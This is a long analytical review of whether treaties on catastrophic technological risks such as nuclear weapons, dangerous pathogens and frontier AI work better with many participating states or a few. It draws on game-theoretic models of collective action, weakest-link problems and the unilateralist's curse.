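# Broad state participation in governing catastrophic technological risk

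## What broad participation means and how its value can be judged

A few technologies could kill large numbers of people in many countries, and usually only a few states hold them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) put the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with Russia and the United States holding some 83 per cent of the usable ones. A large nuclear war would also harm countries without nuclear weapons, because smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests worldwide. Scientists disagree about how severe these effects would be. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of such threats, cites an estimate of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between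 Russia and the United States. It also cites a rival team that expects less soot and milder effects.

Artificial intelligence follows a similar pattern. Developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, but the risks are worldwide (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Biology fits the pattern less well because many countries have competent laboratories.

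Scholars and diplomats disagree about what this mismatch implies for rule-making. Some argue that the states exposed to a danger should help write, fund and police the rules, and that their involvement will make the rules work better. Others would leave the bargaining to the few states whose behaviour matters most, because they think other states have little to give up.

### Risks and states

A catastrophic technological risk is the risk that a technology, through use, accident or loss of control, causes death or damage on a global or near-global scale. American law uses a wider category. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress listed asteroids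 and supervolcanoes alongside nuclear war and emerging technologies. Those natural threats fall outside the narrower category because no state possesses them, so states cannot bargain with one another over restraint.

A possessor state holds the dangerous technology or hosts its leading developers, and every other state is a non-possessor. States are also ranked by power, though less precisely. Great powers can impose their preferences on much of the world. A small state may be rich, but its population, economy and armed forces are too small to compel larger states. Middle powers lie between the two and have some economic or diplomatic weight. The Italian scholar Giovanni Botero wrote of a middle category of states more than four centuries ago, but Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds that there are still no agreed criteria for the label or list of members. Writers on AI usually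 use it for an advanced economy other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues don't require wealth. They ask instead whether a jurisdiction with some weight as a market or rule-maker hosts a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. France and Canada come close to meeting this test, because the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models, though with less computing power than the cut-off.

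Four countries show how loosely the labels fit. Norway has fewer than six million people and is, by size, a wealthy small state. Yet McNamara's *Middle Powers Are Back in Fashion. Can Ireland Be One of Them?* associates the Nordic countries with middle-power identity because of what they do, such as Norway's mediation between Israel and the Palestinians in the 1990s. Singapore is also small and wealthy. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a 2025 policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, suggests it for a core group of fifteen states and the European Union that would negotiate on advanced AI. Neither Norway nor Kazakhstan is on the memo's list, although *Widening the Scope* (2025), a book on middle powers, devotes a section to Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil when it became independent in 1991 and had sent them to Russia by 1995, so its position changed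 within four years. India possesses nuclear weapons and, by Patrick's account, sees itself as a future great power, but it is a non-possessor in frontier AI. Whether a state is a possessor therefore has to be decided separately for each technology and cannot be inferred from its rank.

States without nuclear weapons also differ in what they want, so their number is a poor guide to how many want other states to give up theirs. Norway, for example, has none but belongs to NATO and relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. A SIPRI researcher told DW, the German broadcaster, that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden, long known as supporters of disarmament, had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO.

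### Five ways of taking part

Many of the examples come from four treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to move towards disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection body. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction under international inspection. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 bans nuclear weapons for its members, none of which has such weapons.

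"Participation" in agreements on catastrophic technological risk can mean shaping the text, voting, joining, paying, or carrying out inspection and enforcement. A state can do one of these without the others, and people who argue for broad participation often shift from one meaning to another.

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, according to Schwab and colleagues; five were Latin American, the rest were high-income countries, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final, so they can still join but only on terms that others wrote. India, by contrast, took part in the 1960s Geneva talks that produced the NPT and then refused to sign it.

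How much a state's vote matters depends on the forum. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, but the Assembly's resolutions are seldom binding. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a review essay by a law professor in Singapore, observes that the more able states were to deploy autonomous weapons, the less willing they were to accept even non-binding commitments on them. A large majority may therefore consist mainly of states with nothing to give up. Under a consensus rule, even the smallest delegation can block a decision.

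Payment and practical work can also be separate from membership. The United States has never ratified the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, yet for years it has helped pay for the treaty's monitoring stations. Denmark helped Germany remove a chemical arsenal from Libya after 2016 without needing to own one itself, and McNamara counts the operation among the Nordic contributions to security. Evaluating a technology is also different from enforcing rules on it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body for evaluating AI lacks the power to act on what it finds.

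*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for countries at all stages of development to take part in setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards. Evidence that a treaty works better with many members would not support this demand, because many states can join a treaty that only a few drafted.

### From an agreement to a lower risk

A claim that wide participation "improves" governance may refer to any of five steps:

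1. An agreement exists.
2. States join it.
3. It has depth, so that members must change what they would otherwise have done.
4. Members comply.
5. The risk falls.

Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the best-known warning, which concerns compliance. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had inferred that enforcement hardly matters. The paper responds with a story about a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose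 what their treaties require, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaties require little.

The same article uses a small model to show why a treaty's difficulty matters. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from the treaty as cuts deepen. The exact figures depend on the utilities and discount rate that Downs and colleagues chose, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that hard treaties will match the good record of easy ones.

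Depth is also hard to measure. Downs and colleagues propose comparing a treaty's requirements with the situation when it was signed, or with a projection of the earlier trend, and admit that both methods are crude. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of trade agreements, distinguishes depth on paper from depth in behaviour, which may differ greatly. A single treaty can also be deep for one member and shallow for another. Under the NPT, a country that never wanted a bomb has to do little beyond accepting some inspections, while a country with a secret weapons programme has to give it up.

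The NPT has been very successful in attracting members, with 191 parties, but its effect on nuclear arsenals is harder to judge. SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals in 2025 and that the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. The world's stock of warheads has still fallen a great deal from its peak above 70,000 in the 1980s, chiefly because the United States and Russia dismantled retired weapons. This reduction looks like the achievement of two states acting on their own, unless pressure from the treaty's other members contributed.

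Every claim therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A treaty can be worth having while the danger grows, if the danger would have grown faster without it. The value of breadth should be judged against the small-group agreement that states could have reached instead. Suppose the risk is R₀ with no agreement, Rₛ with the small-group agreement, and R_b with the broad one. The broad agreement is worth R₀ − R_b, but its breadth is worth only Rₛ − R_b, which can be negative even when the treaty does good. Much advocacy for inclusive treaties compares them with no agreement at all, which overstates the value of breadth.

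AI adds a difficulty at the final step, because private firms decide what to build and when to release it. Chesterman notes that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to keeping their own digital legislation in line with international law but only "called on" companies to respect international principles. Every signatory could therefore comply fully without any developer changing its behavior.

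### The case for many and the case for few

Coverage is the main argument for wide participation, because dangerous work can move to countries that stay outside the rules. Chesterman thinks this is perhaps the strongest reason for a global regime. The argument is most convincing for weakest-link problems, where the least careful participant determines everyone's level of safety, as when one leaking laboratory can start a pandemic. It is much less convincing when a technology is so expensive that only two or three states could acquire it soon.

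Advocates also appeal to legitimacy, which Velasco and colleagues define as the broadly recognised fairness, representativeness and authority of a forum. AI governance scores badly on this measure. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven states were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives and a hundred were party to none. Advocates often assume that states obey rules more readily because they helped to make them, but this is an empirical question. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) explains that small states prefer large forums because multilateral bodies narrow the gap in power, make diplomacy cheaper and constrain large states. These advantages explain the preference but do not show that the resulting rules make anyone safer.

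More participants can bring money, inspectors and sites for monitoring equipment. They can also bring proposals that states that possess the technology have little motive to make. McNamara credits Ireland's UN resolutions of the 1950s and 1960s with a significant part in creating the NPT. In conservation, France and Costa Rica launched a coalition in January 2021 to protect at least 30 per cent of the planet's land and sea. Patrick reports that the parties to the biodiversity convention endorsed the goal less than two years later.

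One argument for a small-group agreement, which the few states whose behaviour matters most negotiate among themselves, is speed. Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit open to every country could lose its focus and struggle to agree on anything. Another argument is depth, since terms that suit every state may demand little of any of them. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, identify a drawback to each approach. A single agreement with uniform terms wastes incentives because the terms don't reflect each state's compliance costs, while tailored bilateral deals multiply the costs of negotiating.

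The need for secrecy also favours small groups. The US government has arranged to examine frontier models before release, through a voluntary testing process that Chesterman describes as classified, and it seems unlikely to share the results with 190 delegations. Smaller groups also have fewer members who can veto a decision, though a large body can decide by majority vote if its members will accept being outvoted. But small groups have drawbacks too. Patrick fears that they may weaken the standing treaty bodies and harden into rival blocs.

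In practice the dispute is often about whether to start with a few states or many. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began with the G7 group of rich democracies and now has forty members; the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have endorsed its standards. Human rights law took the opposite route, and Chesterman describes its founders as deliberately seeking wide commitments before deep ones. AI diplomacy has so far looked more like the money-laundering case. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that middle powers such as Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands lead restricted forums that admit interested outsiders, with the UN as an additional layer.

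### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers use formal models to work out what self-interested states would do under stated assumptions, but the models cannot establish that real governments resemble the states in them. Many are used to look for a self-enforcing agreement, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the others would respond. Formal models are very useful for showing which assumptions an argument depends on. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the supposed conflict between breadth and depth to the assumption that all members must adopt identical policies.

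Experiments are better at showing cause and effect, because a researcher who assigns people at random to larger or smaller groups can attribute the difference in results to group size. But the subjects are usually students or survey respondents with no control over a state's weapons, who play for small sums or answer questions about an imaginary treaty.

Statistical studies examine how states have behaved under real treaties. They consistently risk crediting a treaty with restraint that its members would have shown anyway, an error known as the selection effect. Because the catastrophes at issue have not happened, researchers count weapons programmes, tests or emissions instead, and have to argue that these track the risk.

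Archives can show what officials wanted, what they feared and who changed whose mind, which ratification counts can't. A historian may be able to show that a proposal from a state without nuclear weapons changed a treaty clause. It is much harder to show that the clause stopped a country from building a bomb, because there are few cases to compare and no way to observe what would have happened without it.

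The record on AI governance covers only a few years, and nearly all the global norms so far are non-binding. Much of the literature consists of proposals. Velasco and colleagues say their memo is a practical guide, not an academic research paper, and it would be sensible to read most of the other proposals the same way.

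## Formal models of how the number of participants affects an agreement

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Everyone enjoys a public good, such as clean air or a lower risk of war, whether or not they helped to provide it. In a large group, one member's contribution makes little difference to the result. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, and if all members reason this way, nobody does it. Olson expected better results from small groups and from groups that can coerce their members or reward those who contribute.

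Group size is only part of Olson's theory. According to the anonymous notes in Wikisum's *The logic of collective action*, he distinguished "privileged" groups, in which a member would gain from providing the good even if it paid for all of it, from "latent" groups, in which nobody would notice if one member stopped contributing. A world of 190 states could count as privileged if a single rich state cared enough to bear the whole cost. The others would then benefit for free, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

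Large groups can also have an advantage. Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* models groups that lobby against each other for a prize. If the burden on a member rises at least as fast as the square of its effort, the larger group is more effective, even when its members have to divide the prize. This is because spreading the same effort over more members reduces the total burden. One member who supplies 100 units of effort bears a burden of 100², or 10,000, while ten members who supply 10 units each bear only 1,000 between them. The result fits a campaign by many states to change the behaviour of a few better than it fits a decision by states that possess a technology to restrain themselves.

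### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

Olson's argument assumes that contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that they need not. He imagined an island called Anarchia where each citizen builds a dike on their own land. The sea floods the whole island if the weakest dike breaks, so the island's safety depends on the smallest contribution. In other cases only the largest contribution counts. The economist Scott Barrett later sorted global problems the same way. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, and eradicating smallpox depends on the country that does least.

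The value of another participant differs between these cases. When total effort counts, each new member adds a little. When the best effort counts, a new member adds nothing unless it can outdo the leader or help pay for the leader's work. In a weakest-link problem, one absent state can undo all the others' work.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be rarest in weakest-link problems, because a state that neglects its own precautions lowers its own safety as well as everyone else's. They expected it to be most common when only the best effort counts, since everyone can wait for someone else to act. Many real problems are less extreme, and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) examines "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones still help.

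### Why a self-enforcing agreement may stay small

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, set out to prove Olson's conjecture for treaties. Suppose there are 100 identical states, each of which can either restrain itself or carry on as before. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5, and every state, including that one, gains 1. If z states restrain themselves, each of them gets z − 3.5 and every other state gets z. A state that restrained itself alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so without a treaty no state does so. If all 100 restrained themselves, each would get 96.5.

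In the model, states first decide whether to sign. The signatories then jointly choose what is best for them as a group, while each remaining state chooses what is best for itself. If three signatories exercised restraint, each would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. Four signatories would get 0.5 each, so they choose restraint.

None of the four wants to leave. If one did, the other three would no longer benefit from restraint and would abandon it, so the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. But a fifth state has no reason to join. Outside the treaty it gets 4 without restraining itself, while inside it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. If it did join, it would then leave, because the other four would continue their restraint without it.

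The four signatories produce a gain of 386 for the world, which is 4 per cent of the 9,650 that full cooperation would produce. Nearly all of that gain goes to the 96 states that do nothing.

With these payoffs, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. Barrett's formula gives the following results for higher costs.

| Cost of restraint | Signatories out of 100 | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all cooperated |
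|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 |
| 20.5 | 21 | 1,670 | 7,950 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 2,525 | 4,950 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When restraint costs more, more states join the treaty, because it takes a larger group to make the treaty worthwhile and any member's departure would then end it. But the higher cost also reduces the gains from cooperation. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small. In this model, then, broad membership is not evidence that a treaty achieves much.

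Barrett finds that the limit is again four when states can threaten retaliation over many years. Game theorists have shown that patient states can sustain cooperation in a group of any size if they all threaten to abandon it forever after one violation. Barrett doubts that they would carry out such a threat, since they could always meet and start again. He therefore considers a milder punishment, in which the offender alone exercises restraint for a period. With the numbers above, each punisher gets 1 in that period. If the group forgave the offender at once, each member would get the group's size minus 3.5. In a group of four this is 0.5, so the members prefer to punish. In a group of five it is 1.5, so they would rather forgive, and the threat does not deter a would-be offender who knows this.

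In the dispute about compliance, Downs and colleagues blamed shallow treaties on states' unwillingness to take on the burden of enforcement. Barrett assumed that every signatory keeps its promises and still found that only four states would sign, because states in his model are free not to.

Other models predict much larger agreements, for instance by letting states bind themselves for a fixed number of years, or by assuming that a departure causes a long and damaging delay before the next agreement. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that membership can grow from a small start when signatories cooperate only partially. It also finds that broad agreements are shallower and shorter-lived than narrow ones.

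The assumption of identical states is a more serious problem for dangerous technologies, because most states have nothing to restrain. If only four of the 100 states had the technology, the four-member treaty would already include all of them. If five had it, the fifth would lose 2.5 by joining, since it would give up 3.5 and gain 1. The 95 states without the technology could make up this loss by contributing less than 0.03 each. They would have a strong reason to do so, but each would prefer that the other 94 contribute instead.

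### Catastrophes with a threshold

Some disasters may occur only if the world's total effort falls below a critical level. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) found that this can make cooperation much easier. In its example, six players have €40 each and must together contribute €120 or face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they have kept. A treaty asks each of them for €20. If one player leaves, the other five can reduce their total contribution to €84, because the leaver will still find it worthwhile to pay the missing €36. The leaver then keeps €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept inside the treaty, so nobody leaves.

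The players in this example have no incentive to cheat, so they only have to agree on how much each contributes, which treaties help them do well. But the result requires that everyone knows where the threshold lies and that the benefit of avoiding the disaster far exceeds the contributions needed. If the threshold is uncertain, contributing slightly less only makes disaster slightly more likely, and players usually have an incentive to free ride again. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster doesn't have this effect in Barrett's model. Threshold uncertainty is a problem for most catastrophic technological risks, because nobody knows how many nuclear explosions would ruin the world's harvests or how capable an AI system would have to be before its developers lost control of it.

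### When one careless state is enough

Suppose that each of 200 states has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a global disaster, for example through a laboratory leak, and that these chances are independent. The world avoids disaster only if none of the 200 states causes one, so the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If 150 states join an agreement and each cuts its risk to 0.1 per cent, the yearly risk falls to 1 − (0.999¹⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰), or about 48 per cent. If all 200 join, it falls to about 18 per cent. With 150 members, the 50 outsiders are a quarter of the world's states but account for 77 per cent of the expected disasters.

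Joining becomes more attractive as membership grows. Suppose a disaster would cost each state 1,000 and precautions cost each state 5. A state that acts alone lowers the global risk by 0.12 percentage points, which is worth only 1.2 to it. If the other 199 states have already acted, the same precautions lower the risk by 0.74 points, which is worth 7.4. The benefit exceeds the cost once 157 others have joined. Beyond that point even a selfish state wants to take part, so diplomats only need to get membership that far.

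This encouraging result depends on the very high risks in the example, which imply two disasters a year on average. If each state's risk were 0.001 per cent a year, the global risk would be about 0.2 per cent. An agreement of 150 states that cut their risks tenfold would reduce this to 0.065 per cent, so broad membership would still help. But each state would gain almost the same from its own precautions however many others had joined, so states would have as much reason to free-ride as in Barrett's 100-state example.

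The case for broad participation also depends on the assumption that all states are equally dangerous. If five states each have a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster and the other 195 pose no risk, the global risk is the same 87 per cent as with 200 states at 1 per cent each. If those five cut their risks tenfold, the global figure falls to about 16 per cent. An agreement among the five would then directly reduce the risk as much as universal membership could.

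The assumption that accidents are independent is also doubtful, because states may buy the same faulty equipment or copy the same unsafe procedure. In the extreme case, a single shared fault causes an accident in every unprotected state at once, so 200 states that each have a 1 per cent risk produce a global risk of only 1 per cent. Precautions in 150 of them do not lower that risk, because the fault still causes accidents in the other 50. The risk falls to 0.1 per cent only when the last state joins. This is the strict form of Hirshleifer's weakest link. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his earlier article, gives it as X = min xᵢ, where X is the common level of safety and xᵢ is each member's contribution.

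An agreement can change the risk in states that haven't joined it. If researchers move dangerous work to the 50 non-member states, and the risk in each of them doubles to 2 per cent, the 150-member agreement leaves a global risk of 69 per cent instead of 48 per cent.

### Does breadth make agreements shallow?

These examples hold the treaty's requirements fixed, but states bargain over those requirements, and a demanding draft may deter the states least willing to change. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, a 1998 paper by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, observes that many organisations start small and expand, and argues that states have a rational motive for building them this way.

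Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states in a line, from the one that wants to pollute least to the one that wants to pollute most. Members choose a single limit for everyone by majority vote, so they adopt the limit preferred by the member in the middle. That member is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five that want to pollute least join, which makes the treaty deeper. The founders can admit the other states later, as those states become more willing.

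A stricter treaty may reduce pollution less if fewer states join. Suppose the eleven states' preferred levels of pollution are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, and that states already below a treaty's limit don't increase their pollution to reach it. Total pollution without a treaty is 66. The five-member treaty reduces it only to 63, because the six heaviest polluters stay outside. The less strict eleven-member treaty reduces it to 51. Getting the heavy polluters to sign is difficult, since a state that loses the vote can refuse to join.

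Gilligan replies to Downs and colleagues with a model in which members can take on different duties. In his main example, four states each prefer to pollute at a level of 1, and a fifth prefers a level of 2. One of the four proposes the treaty.

| | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with the fifth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
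| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

When the reluctant fifth state joins, the three ordinary members cut more and get a reduction by the heaviest polluter in return. The proposer uses part of the gain to cut less itself, but total pollution is still more than a third lower than under the smaller treaty. The committed states do not have to relax their limits to suit the reluctant one.

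However, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty and forces everyone to renegotiate, which he acknowledges is a limitation. His model is therefore a good answer to the claim that reluctant members must dilute a treaty, but it doesn't solve Barrett's problem of states that prefer not to join at all.

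Agreements that tailor duties to each state also take longer to negotiate, the drawback that Thompson and Verdier emphasise. Some rules cannot vary between states. A complete ban on a weapon, for example, sets the same level, zero, for everyone. The NPT used a crude version of Gilligan's approach, with one set of duties for the five recognised nuclear powers and another for everyone else.

### Minimum participation and penalties for outsiders

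Negotiators can give each signature more weight with a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it. If the treaty in Barrett's example required all 100, each state would get 96.5 with the treaty and 0 without it, so all would sign. But if one refused, the other 99 could still get 95.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the state that refused would get 99 without contributing. Only a minimum of four is credible in that example.

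Barrett notes that most real treaties end up with more parties than their minimum-participation clauses require. He infers that these clauses usually do less to deter free riding than to help states coordinate, so that no state has to bear the costs before enough others are ready. A demanding clause can also give individual states a veto. For example, the 1996 test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several still haven't.

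The economist William Nordhaus instead proposed penalizing outsiders. *Earth stewardship* briefly describes his climate club, in which members give one another trade benefits that outsiders don't receive, and any country can join by adopting the club's climate policies. Nordhaus's 2015 version puts a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

In Barrett's example with 100 states, a state saves 2.5 by staying outside the treaty. If each member imposes such a tariff, costing an outsider 0.05, about fifty members are enough to cancel this saving. A larger club would attract all the remaining states, while a smaller one would shrink back to four members. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise concludes, in general terms, that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, so states may reach full cooperation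 or remain at very little cooperation.

The arithmetic gives states without the technology a role, because their markets count towards the fifty. But it leaves out what tariffs cost the states that impose them. Members pay more for imports and may face retaliation, so they may not carry out the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. A penalty on outsiders also doesn't make members keep their promises. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes the incentive to ratify a demanding treaty from the incentives to stay in it and to comply with it. A treaty needs all three.

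### The unilateralist's curse

Besides free riding, restraint can fail through what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several well-meaning actors can each take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Each judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and each may be wrong. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see this and hold back, but the harm will still occur if even one mistakenly judges the step beneficial and takes it.

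Suppose that each actor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step to be safe, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one actor takes the step is 5 per cent with one actor, 23 per cent with five and 64 per cent with twenty. The risk therefore grows with the number of states able to act, even if none of them is selfish or hostile, which is an argument for limiting the spread of a technology.

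It also supports making decisions together. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that actors defer to the group's judgement. If the twenty actors agreed to go ahead only with a majority, the chance of a mistake would be less than one in a billion if their errors were independent. In reality their errors would be far from independent, since they would read the same studies and listen to many of the same experts. A vote would still protect them against a single eccentric judgement. The decision needs to bind only those who could act, but states that could not act may still improve it if they bring different information.

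The same arithmetic applies to objections under a consensus rule. If each of 190 states has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a good agreement, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 85 per cent. Requiring consensus can therefore prevent useful agreements, even though it also protects against reckless acts that any one of many states could commit.

### Which technologies fit which model

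Ozone-depleting chemicals are a total-effort problem, but an unusually easy one. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. In his model, this means restraint cost less than 1. The difficulty was winning over poorer countries and stopping production from moving to states outside the treaty. Payments and trade measures were used to address these problems.

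For nuclear weapons, the model depends on the aim. The harm from a large war depends partly on how many warheads exist, and since two states hold most of them, a small-group agreement can achieve most of the possible reduction in warheads. An agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has to include the states that could build a bomb, because each new nuclear state could start a war by mistake or on purpose. There are many more such states than the nine that already have a bomb, but far fewer than 190.

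Research on dangerous pathogens, with its many capable laboratories, comes closest to the 200-state example. But the risks are unequal, so an agreement that left out a few countries with large programmes would miss much of the danger. Vaccines depend more on the best effort, since one good vaccine can protect the whole world if its makers share it. Chemical weapons fit all these models poorly because their harm is usually local.

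Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, fits the unilateralist's curse because one state might be able to afford it and might believe it would help everyone.

Frontier AI currently resembles the five-state version of the weakest-link example, because most of its leading developers are in two countries. While this remains true, an agreement among a small group of states could cover most of the risk. If dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, or if a developer publishes even one dangerous model for anyone to download, the problem moves towards the 200-state version. AI safety research is closer to a best-effort problem, because one laboratory's discovery could protect everyone, but only if the other developers adopt it.

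## How states without the technology influence those that have it

In the formal models, most states without a dangerous technology can do little except benefit from other states' restraint or help pay for it. Real governments have tried many other ways to influence the states that have the technology. The political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power provides a test of these attempts: one actor has power over another to the extent that it gets the other to do something it would not otherwise do. By this test, a small state exercises no power when it proposes something a great power was about to do anyway. *Small States, Great Power?* (Long 2017) applies Dahl's definition to small states and finds three possible sources of power: owning something unusual, having a great power that listens to them, and acting together.

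### Setting the agenda and drafting the text

A state without the technology can bring a problem before an international body and write the first draft of a solution. If other delegations amend that draft instead of starting again, the state that wrote it has largely decided which questions they discuss. States that have the technology must then accept a text they would not have written, work to change it, or take the blame for refusing it. Ireland took this approach with its UN resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons.

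Small states can influence those with the technology because they don't have to work on every issue. *Small State Foreign Policy* observes that a small foreign ministry can put its few people on the issues that matter most to it. Its informality and the freedom it gives its diplomats can also help in a negotiation. Timing also matters. Long cites research on Latin American governments that shaped the regional agenda while the United States was busy elsewhere, and had their preferred solutions ready when it turned back to the region.

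Drafting by states without the technology fails to influence possessors when possessors rewrite the text in the last days of talks or move the talks to another forum. Evidence that drafting mattered would be a clause that first appeared in a small state's paper, that a possessor opposed, and that survived into the final text with its meaning intact. Authorship alone proves little, because a great power may ask an ally to present a proposal on its behalf.

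### Votes and vetoes

More than 100 countries belong to the Forum of Small States, according to the International Institute for Peace's *Beyond Great Powers* (2026). That is over half of the UN's 193 members, but less than the two-thirds that the General Assembly requires on important questions. A majority can start negotiations that states that have the technology would have blocked under a consensus rule. It cannot make those states sign the resulting treaty, though the treaty may make staying out more embarrassing. In 1998 a coalition of small and medium-sized states won the vote to create the International Criminal Court over the objections of several large ones, but the United States, China and Russia are still not members.

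Majorities are also hard to hold together. *Small State Foreign Policy* notes that small states have few interests in common, except on questions about size itself, such as voting rules. A state that has the technology can win some of them over with aid or threats. When it does so, or fights to keep a subject in a body that works by consensus, that is good evidence that it expects a vote to matter.

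Under a consensus rule, or in a treaty that needs a particular state's ratification, one government can hold out for better terms. Hungary, with fewer than ten million people, was the last NATO member to approve Sweden's accession, in February 2024, and did so just after agreeing to buy four more Swedish fighter aircraft. The tactic works only against states that want the agreement, and a state that dislikes a proposed limit on its own weapons will be glad if another state blocks it. Holding out is therefore more useful for winning concessions, such as a promise of disarmament in return for non-proliferation, than for restraining an unwilling state. It fails if the others go ahead without the holdout or put enough pressure on it. If it works, the terms should be better when the state consents than when it first refused.

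### Stigma and norms

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes a three-stage "life cycle". First, committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. They usually need an organisation to work from, such as the Red Cross or a UN agency. Once enough governments have done so, others follow in a "cascade", because they want to conform, to appear legitimate or to think well of themselves. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many norms never get beyond the first stage.

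A norm can spread without a great power leading it, as women's suffrage did. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. An organised campaign began in the United States in 1848. It took until 1930 for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage, but some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, whereas some later adopters faced none.

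Finnemore and Sikkink infer from cases like this that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted a norm, which today would be 65 states. They admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. The threshold is also a weak guide to new norms because it comes from looking back at successful ones.

Which states adopt the norm also matters. Some are "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and others because of their moral standing. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it in the middle of that year, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. More than 120 states signed the treaty in December, but the United States refused.

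The states that possess a dangerous technology are nearly always critical states. Non-possessors could easily pass the one-third mark on their own without reducing the risk. Stigma would then have to reach possessors indirectly, through their voters, allies, officers, scientists and banks, and it will have less effect on a government that can ignore or silence them.

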